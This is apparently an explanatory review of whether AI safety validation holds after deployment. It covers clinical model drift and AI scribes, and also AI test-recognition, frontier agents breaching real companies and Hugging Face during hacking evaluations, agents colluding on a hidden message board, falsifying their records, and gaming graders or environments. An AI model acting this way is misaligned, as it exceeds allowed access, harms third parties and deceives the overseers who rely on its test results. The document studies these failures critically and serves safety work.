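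In a letter that shares the Polish paper's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that practising a task less when a tool does it reliably isn't necessarily harmful, provided the institution preserves the skills it would need if the tool failed. The audits would let a clinic measure unaided skill instead of assuming it, but the clinic would need enough AI-off examinations to detect a decline. Even with 795 examinations before AI exposure and 648 after, the Polish study's uncertainty range was almost nine percentage points wide.

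Breast screening also needs a fallback when the AI is working normally. The Google model could not process the mammograms of 8.7% of the women in the London study, for reasons such as implants or extra images, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that a human second reader must remain available. If the model stopped working, people would have to do about 85% more first and second readings, though fewer arbitrations. A centre that had cut staff because the AI reduced its workload might then have too few readers, even if they had all kept their skills.

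## Does validation of a clinical model last once the model is in use?

AI may change the skills of the doctors who work with it, and it can also change the records and outcomes that a hospital later uses to judge it. This matters most for models that predict what will happen to a patient, such as whether someone on a ward will need intensive care within a day. Developers validate these models by comparing their predictions on past patients' records with what happened. A safety case that cites the result assumes that future records and outcomes will arise in the same way. But once the model is in use, staff treat the patients it flags, which changes the outcomes, and they also change how and when they record information.

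Validation studies usually report a model's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 patients given a 40% risk have the event. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a random patient who has the event received a higher score than a random patient who does not, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has 0.5.

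### When treatment makes a good model look bad

In an invented example, a model gives each of 100 ward patients a 40% risk of serious deterioration, and without treatment 40 of them would deteriorate. Doctors respond by treating all 100, which prevents 30 of the 40 cases. An auditor who compares predictions with outcomes finds 10 cases instead of 40 and concludes that the model overestimates risk fourfold. But the model is as accurate as before, because it correctly predicted how many patients would deteriorate without the treatment it prompted.

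The model's ranking also seems to get worse. Suppose the model gave another 100 patients a 15% risk, nobody treated them, and 15 deteriorated. Without treatment in either group, the AUROC would have been 0.66. With the first group treated, it is 0.44, which is worse than guessing, because the patients with higher scores deteriorated less often than those with lower scores.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that such a model is hard to recalibrate when treatment successfully prevents the events it predicts. Suppose the hospital in the example adjusts the model to give these patients a 10% risk, while doctors treat only patients above 20%. The next 100 similar patients trigger no warning and receive no treatment, and 40 of them deteriorate, 30 more than before the adjustment.

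Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect using a published model and real patient records. They marked some of the flagged but untreated patients as treated. If one of these patients had the adverse event, they deleted it with a probability that represented the treatment's effectiveness. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, though the model had not changed. The lowest figure comes from an extreme case in which nearly every flagged patient receives a nearly perfect treatment, so almost all the remaining events happen to patients the model did not flag.

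### Working out what would have happened

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how many flagged patients would have had the event if the model had not been in use:

risk without the model = observed risk among flagged patients − (model's effect on the overall event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 100 flagged patients in the example were among 1,000 on the hospital's wards. The model prevented 30 events, so it changed the overall event rate by −3 percentage points. It flagged 10% of patients, and 10% of the flagged patients had the event. The corrected risk is 10% − (−3% ÷ 10%), or 40%, which matches the original prediction.

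Ansari and colleagues calculate the −3 points, which nobody can observe directly. They multiply the treatment's effect on the patients who receive it by the share of patients treated, then subtract the same product for the period before the model was in use. In the example, treatment lowers risk by 30 points and the share treated rises from zero to 10%.

The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If treatment lowers risk by 30 percentage points but the hospital estimates 20, the corrected risk is 30%, and a perfectly calibrated model still seems to overestimate. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients could bias the estimate, and that no test can rule this out. Their method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one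 prediction per patient.

They tested the method on a million simulated patients, and the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. Some facts that affected a patient's risk were visible only to the simulated doctors, but these doctors ignored them when deciding whom to treat. Real doctors use such facts constantly, for instance when a patient looks worse than the test results suggest. The simulation therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show how well the method would work on a real ward.

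Judging the model only on patients who received no treatment is simpler, but *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) points out that these patients are rarely typical, since hospitals often decide whom to treat by applying a threshold to a risk score. A hospital could avoid this problem by randomly assigning some patients to standard care whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews this option and notes its practical difficulties. Ansari and colleagues also raise an ethical difficulty, because withholding the predictions may put patients at risk once doctors rely on them.

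Chen and colleagues also show that data from treated patients can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. If a model gives its highest scores to the patients whom treatment helps most, those patients have fewer events because they were treated, and the model's ranking of patients looks less accurate. Another model that is worse at identifying them can then appear better. Chen and colleagues propose reweighting the treated patients in a randomised trial to resemble untreated patients, so that a hospital can use data from the whole trial instead of only the control group.

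### When a harmful model keeps its accuracy

A model can also stay accurate because acting on its predictions makes them come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients expected to live longest. Fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit.

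Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. It also treats 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the hospital starts using the model, the patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy, and 20 more of them die within six months. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more, which makes patients easier to rank.

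The formal result of van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a deliberately simple case. The outcome, the treatment and the patient characteristic that the model uses each have two possible values. Before the model is in use, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and the outcome is not certain in either patient group. Under these conditions, the AUROC cannot fall if treatment makes the predicted outcome at least as likely in both groups. The model causes harm if the hospital withdraws treatment from a group that it helped, or starts treating a group that it hurts. A model can therefore cause harm without its AUROC falling, and neither result depends on how accurate the model was on historical data.

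Under the same conditions, a change in the AUROC reveals whether patients gained or lost, but only to someone who knows how the hospital treated them before:

| Whom the hospital treats after adopting the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
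| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row of the table and the ward example in the last. Hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and an AUROC can change for reasons unrelated to treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals adopted without proper evaluation, and do not recommend relying on it for new ones.

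Their result on calibration is more surprising. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, for every kind of patient either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. In the ward example, the model would stay perfectly calibrated if there were 40 events among the 100 treated patients, but that would mean the treatment had prevented nothing. So a model that guides treatment successfully should lose some calibration.

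This too holds only if nothing else has changed. On a real ward, treatment might prevent events while patients arrive sicker in ways the model can't detect, and the two effects could cancel out. Steady accuracy after deployment therefore shows that the predictions still match what happens to patients under current care, but not that care has improved. Declining accuracy, likewise, doesn't show that the model has become worse.

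A hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model to learn whether they benefit from it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour cluster-randomised trials, in which some caregivers get the model and others do not, but these trials are slow and expensive. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a cheaper design based on the treatment threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the treatment. This comparison provides little evidence about patients far from the threshold.

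Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. A new version trained on those deaths predicts 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital could never learn this from its own data.

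Similar feedback has already occurred in practice. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes a case reported by Day and colleagues. A deployed model influenced how people classified results, and those classifications then became part of the retraining data and affected how good the updated model appeared to be. The review suggests that judging later versions fairly may require separate data that people have reviewed independently.

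### Four models that nobody changed

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four deployed systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicts which inpatients will move to intensive care within a day. System B predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the systems' parameters, input definitions, thresholds or intended use during the study.

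Kopanitsa measured calibration mainly by its slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate. When the slope is below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC after month 6 | Slope at validation | Slope in first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
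| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A second calibration measure, the intercept, should be 0, but for System A it fell from 0.02 to −0.36. If both of System A's later calibration figures come from a single regression, as is common, a predicted risk of 70% corresponded to an actual risk of about 56%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%. Errors of this size would put some patients on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

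In Systems A and B, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late. The pattern is less clear in System D, where the AUROC had already fallen from 0.86 to 0.83 at six months, while the slope was still statistically compatible with 1.

Kopanitsa then asked which other changes accompanied the loss of calibration. Some indicators described the workflow, including the share of inputs missing when the model ran, the delay before data reached it, and changes in which inputs were available. Others described the patients. On a standardised scale, the association between missing inputs and the slope ranged from −0.42 in System A to −0.21 in System D. The association for changes in patient demographics was between −0.03 and −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. In Systems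 A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and fields that staff had not yet filled in.

A plausible explanation is that the models were validated on fuller records than they received in use. But a hospital's demographics may change little in two years, which would limit how much of the decline they could explain. Missing inputs also rose over the same months that calibration fell, and any two steady trends tend to correlate. Kopanitsa included time in the main pooled analysis and found that changes in the workflow indicators tended to come before the decline in performance. This makes coincidence less likely, but Kopanitsa presents the results as associations, not causes.

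The treatment effect could also explain part of the drift. Systems A and B, which lost the most calibration, prompt urgent action, one through a list that ward teams review and the other through live alerts. Successfully treating high-risk patients would produce the same pattern, in which high predictions turn out too high. But Kopanitsa reports a narrow range for the outcome rate (8.7% to 9.1% for System A), which is some evidence against a large preventive effect. Systems A and B also had the largest increases in missing inputs. Kopanitsa notes that predictions may have influenced later outcomes but did not model this, so the study can't separate the effect of treatment from that of missing inputs.

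Staff can check workflow indicators, such as missing or late inputs, as soon as the model runs, while outcomes take one to three days to arrive for System A and two to eight weeks for System C. Treatment is also less likely to distort the indicators, because they are recorded before most of its effects appear. Kopanitsa therefore recommends using the indicators for early warning and outcomes for later confirmation. A rise in missing inputs is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that predictions have become worse, and a hospital can't work out how many false alarms to expect from an association alone.

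All four systems came from one organisation, and Kopanitsa anonymised them, so outsiders can't check what else changed there. Kopanitsa also warns against treating the size of the drift as typical. But the study shows that a model's calibration can worsen considerably in under two years even if nobody changes the model, which is enough to refute a safety case that assumes an unchanged model stays calibrated.

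How a hospital delivers a model's predictions can matter as much as the inputs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of a widely used sepsis model in one regional health system. Scoring every prediction is realistic only if someone sees every alert, but many hospitals let staff mute this model's alerts for a while to avoid overwhelming them. When the analysis accounted for muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered early false alarms, and muting those also silenced the alerts that would have come at the right time.

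### AI scribes and the tools that read their notes

A hospital can also change a model's inputs by buying another AI product, such as an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. In *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, Togunwa and Platt (2026) point out that risk models, quality measures and alerts all draw on these notes, so a small change in how the notes are written can affect many other tools.

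*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 annual check-ups at two Massachusetts health systems. Of these visits, 5,076 used an AI scribe, and the rest had a human scribe or none. Castro and colleagues matched the groups on age, sex, race and previous depression diagnosis. Patients in every group averaged 1.2 out of 27 on a standard depression questionnaire, so the groups seem to have had similar levels of depression.

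However, notes from AI scribes scored highest for all six kinds of psychiatric symptom that Castro and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4o rate from 0 to 10. For negative emotions, the average was 2.05 with an AI scribe, 1.79 with a human scribe and 1.57 in recent visits with no scribe. Human scribes wrote the longest notes, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. AI scribes may have recorded symptoms that doctors leave out, or GPT-4o may have given higher scores because of how AI scribes write.

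Yet doctors were less likely to respond to depression when they used an AI scribe. They recorded a depression diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or made a mental health referral in 14% of these visits, compared with 17% of recent visits without a scribe. After adjustment, the odds were 17% lower with a scribe. Most of the gap came from diagnosis codes, which doctors entered in 9% of visits with a scribe and 12% without one. Prescriptions and referrals hardly differed, so the evidence that patients received less treatment is weak. Doctors who chose to use a scribe, or were offered one early, may also have differed from the others in ways the study could not measure.

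Diagnosis codes matter for a model that predicts depression, even if treatment stayed the same. Suppose a hospital validated such a model on notes that doctors wrote themselves, using diagnosis codes as the outcome. If the doctors then started using AI scribes, the notes would seem to describe more symptoms while the codes recorded fewer cases. The model would probably predict higher risks and appear to be wrong more often, although the patients were no more depressed than before.

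No published study appears to have measured whether an existing clinical model became less accurate after its hospital introduced AI scribes. The closest evidence is an experiment in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026). It added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models existed, then asked seven language models to summarise each patient's stay. All seven produced summaries that matched the doctors' own less closely than when the added text was copied from existing notes. When AI text made up half the record, the main model's rated accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets of the same length. The effect is modest, about half the normal variation between two attempts at the same summary.

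Liu and colleagues also had an AI model reword the copied notes without changing their content, and this did almost no harm. The problem therefore came from what the AI summaries included, not from their wording.

In a second test, they added a possible diagnosis that the record did not otherwise mention. The main model repeated it in 25% of summaries when the diagnosis often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. Standard quality scores did not detectably change. A doctor reviewed 24 cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the doctor thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

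Liu and colleagues planted the unsupported diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real scribes add them. The models it tested summarise records, and a model that predicts sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results might hardly be affected.

The effects could be larger if developers train new models on AI-written notes. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes an extreme case in which models learned from the output of earlier models over several generations. In one set of 790 clinical notes, the number of distinct words and word fragments fell by 69%, and the models tended to lose uncommon findings. Real hospital records will mix human and AI writing, so any loss should be slower.

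Many hospitals introduce scribes one clinic at a time, so they could measure the effect on existing tools fairly cheaply. They could run the same risk model in clinics with and without scribes, and compare how its inputs, scores and calibration change in each.

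## Do tests of an AI model hold when it can recognise or act outside the test?

People who test ordinary software usually assume that it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, and that it stays inside the test environment. Both assumptions hold for a sepsis model that gives the same score for the same record, whether a validation team or a ward supplies it, and can only return that score. A manufacturer can break the first assumption on purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. General-purpose AI models can break both without anyone intending it. They can infer that a prompt is probably a test, and when they work as agents, they can use tools that reach other computers.

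### How laboratories measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is probably testing it. Suppose one model always behaves well and another does so only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises every test, the two get identical results, so a customer can't tell from the results which one they have bought.

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments in an automated audit than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a change in their wording than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. The increase is also relative, so the rate could have risen from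 10% to 13% or from 50% to 65%.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses cases where it recognises the test but doesn't say so. In its work on simulated deployments, Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs in which the model had not mentioned a test, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

Researchers can also find the activity inside a model that represents being in a test, inhibit it, and run the tests again. If the model then behaves worse, the original results were too favourable, and the size of the change suggests by how much. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the new model, describes this experiment on honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and on longer simulated exchanges.

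Anthropic used inhibition again on Claude Opus 4.8. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model describes "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how its output will be graded. Anthropic judged that these trends had only modest effects on behaviour but were worth watching. It also reports preliminary evidence that the model took graders into account without mentioning them.

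Inhibiting a model's awareness of being tested can bias the results in either direction. If it removes only part of the awareness, the model may still behave better than it would outside a test. If it disturbs other parts of the model's reasoning, the model may behave worse for reasons unrelated to awareness.

### Are the results inflated?

In an invented example, an auditor runs 1,000 scenarios and a model misbehaves in 17 of them, or 1.7%. Assume the worst about awareness, which is that the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognised a share *a* of the scenarios, then:

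misbehaviour rate when it doesn't recognise a test = observed rate ÷ (1 − a)

| Share of scenarios recognised | Rate when the model doesn't recognise a test |
|---|---|
| 15% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 17% |

If the model mentions a test in 15% of runs, and recognises one only in those runs, the correction to the results is small. Those who think the effect is small enough to bound can argue that even this correction is too large, because recognition rarely changes behaviour completely. Anyone who thinks the results are inflated can reply that nobody knows in what share of runs the model recognises a test without saying so, and that the correction grows quickly as that share approaches 100%.

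The formula also relies on the recognised scenarios being otherwise similar to the rest. In the Mythos Preview audit, clear cases of awareness came mainly from the most extreme scenarios. Those may also be the scenarios most likely to make a model misbehave, in which case the true rate would be higher than the formula gives.

If the auditor sees no misbehaviour, the formula returns zero whatever the share. A common rule of thumb is that after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs would therefore suggest a rate below 0.3%, but if the model recognised 900 of them as tests, the limit based on the other 100 is 3%.

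For Opus 4.8, the published evidence suggests a modest effect, at least for misbehaviour common enough to appear in tests. It provides much less information about misbehaviour that a model would attempt only when confident it was not being tested. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) expected that near-future models might be able to intentionally subvert many of its alignment assessments, and called the evaluation awareness of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 a warning sign.

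Both readings depend on a model behaving better when it suspects a test. But in 2026, some models described their surroundings as simulated and then attacked real companies.

### Tests that reached real companies

AI developers measure a model's hacking ability before release, usually with some safeguards off so that the result reflects what the model can do. A common exercise is capture the flag, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The exercise is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside it.

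In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during these evaluations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment in September. In all four, the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet.

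| Model | What it did | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet investigated in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly described them as simulated |
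| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party systems | Took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped |

The assumption that somebody had sealed the environment was false. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the connection. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. Its search of about 141,000 runs missed a set of transcripts, one of which turned out in August to record an incident that had gone unnoticed since January. The two organisations that Anthropic reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

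### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so they arguably had reasonable grounds for treating real systems as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

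The change came partly from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after altering the evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results without the preceding context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

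This is a problem for measuring evaluation awareness by counting a model's comments that it is in a test. A model may write such a comment to excuse its next step, so the count measures rationalisation as well as recognition. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer, so being observed did affect its answers, at least in follow-up questions.

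Anthropic also revised its view of the model that stopped. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. In July, that stop had been one of Anthropic's reasons for cautious optimism.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't distinguish a model that attacks only simulated targets, which does no harm, from a dangerous one that is too quick to call its target simulated.

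A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation has less reason for restraint, so safety during a test may depend almost entirely on the sealed environment. A company that counts the model's good conduct as a separate safeguard may therefore overestimate its protection.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, and intended each AI agent to work alone and without open internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

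The agents' isolation had failed well before the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving messages for one another during training |
| 26 May | Agents gain unintended internet access; around this time an internal team observes some of the activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an evaluation with an improvised message board; they advise that it need not stop |
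| 4–7 July | Agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | An alert starts an investigation, which connects OpenAI's agents to the attack |

The assumption of isolation was therefore false for about ten weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. People had seen signs of the problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant.

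A third assumption, that the tasks were solvable, had failed. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer the test asked for, but thought the grader would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

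The failure also made the test less reliable as evidence. A score is supposed to measure what one agent can do alone, but these agents shared discoveries, so their results weren't independent. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An investigator who treats a transcript as a neutral record assumes that the agent couldn't alter it.

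METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

OpenAI points out that customers use its models under different conditions from those in the incident. In a test it built afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This result is a good reason not to use the incident to predict what ChatGPT will do, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI's own research systems, where the models ran without those protections.

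### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, confirm that each task is solvable in principle, and state what is in and out of scope. It also asks them to give the model an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a description ("You do not have internet access"). This change is small but sensible, because if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the description becomes false and encourages the model to treat real systems as fictional, while the instruction still applies.

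Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include one, though it expects that other gaps remain.

OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI now treats isolation as an assumption that can stop being true. It concludes that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because several unrelated changes can combine to break it, and recommends having AI agents continually try to break each guarantee.

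### How Anthropic's safety arguments changed

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases for its own models. The 2025 pilot report assesses whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage an organisation that uses it and thereby contribute to a later catastrophe. The *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, covers much the same risk for Mythos Preview.

| | Pilot report, 2025 | Risk update, April 2026 |
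|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Very low, but not completely negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Ability | Unreliable on complex agentic tasks longer than tens of minutes | Highly capable, though not fully reliable, on many tasks that take a specialist hours or days |
| Concealment | Can't reliably hide its reasoning or tracks on complex tasks | Not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence |
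| Goals | Unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | No dangerous coherent goals, but some willingness to misbehave to complete difficult tasks |
| Similarity to earlier models | Supports the conclusions about ability and concealment | Still some evidence, but with less weight than before |

The pilot and the update both give a rating of "very low", but much of the support for it had changed. In the pilot, the claim about ability also supported the claim about concealment, because a model that often makes mistakes would probably fail visibly if it attempted sabotage. Anthropic could not reuse that reasoning for a model that completes day-long tasks. The update instead separates two questions: whether the model would attempt harm, and whether monitoring and security would stop it.

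In the pilot, Anthropic openly addresses evaluation awareness by asking, after each of its three claims, whether deception could have distorted the evidence. Concealment would have required Opus 4 to work out reliably that it was in a test without using its written reasoning, which Anthropic considered unlikely. This assumption about the model is clearly stated, and it needs checking again for each successor. The pilot's stated scope includes Opus 4.1 but excludes Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. By February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included a separate claim that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment, with a subsection on evaluation awareness and realism.

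Containment was harder to check from the safety argument alone. The April update lists the isolation of training and evaluation environments among its safeguards. It also argues that earlier models probably had no dangerous hidden goals, because nobody had seen warning signs after their release. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and nobody at Anthropic knew this when the company published the update.

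That incident doesn't refute the argument about hidden goals, because Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model was pursuing anything except its assigned task. But it weakens the inference from an absence of warnings, because Anthropic had missed a serious incident in its own records. In the update, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and warns that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

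In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

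## Can an evaluation be trusted when AI helps to build, grade or calibrate it?

A model can change the result of a test by recognising it and behaving differently, or by helping the people who run it. Anthropic has used its models to repair its evaluation software and to score the transcripts. Other evaluators compare AI with people who are supposed to be working without it, and who are becoming harder to find. A published score looks the same in all these cases, although it now depends on AI in a way older scores did not.

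### A model that debugged its own tests

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. This infrastructure is the software that gives a model its tasks, records what it does and calculates its scores. Anthropic said it worried that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software that measures it. For example, a model could make itself appear less capable by shortening a time limit while fixing an unrelated bug. If an engineer in a hurry approved the change, later scores would be too low.

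Anthropic gave two reasons for not considering this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because some tests that could have revealed such goals may have run on software that the model had repaired. Tests by outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, are probably less affected by this problem. The argument about training methods is not circular, but it relies on experience with earlier models.

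Neither reason covers unintentional mistakes, because a model with no hidden goals can still misunderstand how a score should be calculated. Anthropic accepts that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may approve code changes they don't fully understand. The same shortage of reviewing time affects ordinary software.

Errors in evaluations can go unnoticed until after publication. After releasing the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic improved its detection of cheating and lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73%. It published the Claude Mythos Preview card in April and a day later removed a quotation that had actually come from Opus 4.6. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well models resist attacks, found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used extended reasoning. According to Anthropic, the default setting had changed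 for newer models, and the tests did not set the option explicitly. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of these errors to repairs made by a model, and the BrowseComp correction is tiny, but they show that an evaluation can go wrong without a misaligned model.

The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic for its openness but called for independent evaluators "with real authority". Such evaluators would reduce the circularity more by writing their own test software than by asking Claude to write it.

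### Models that check environments and reports

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section equivalent to the February disclosure, which leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's models still repair their own tests. Anthropic does describe two other jobs that models did.

One was searching for loopholes in the simulated computers on which Anthropic trains its models. Some of these environments showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic had tested the environments for such problems, but with older and weaker models that could not find certain tricks. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its testing procedure. A later audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either encouraged cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training.

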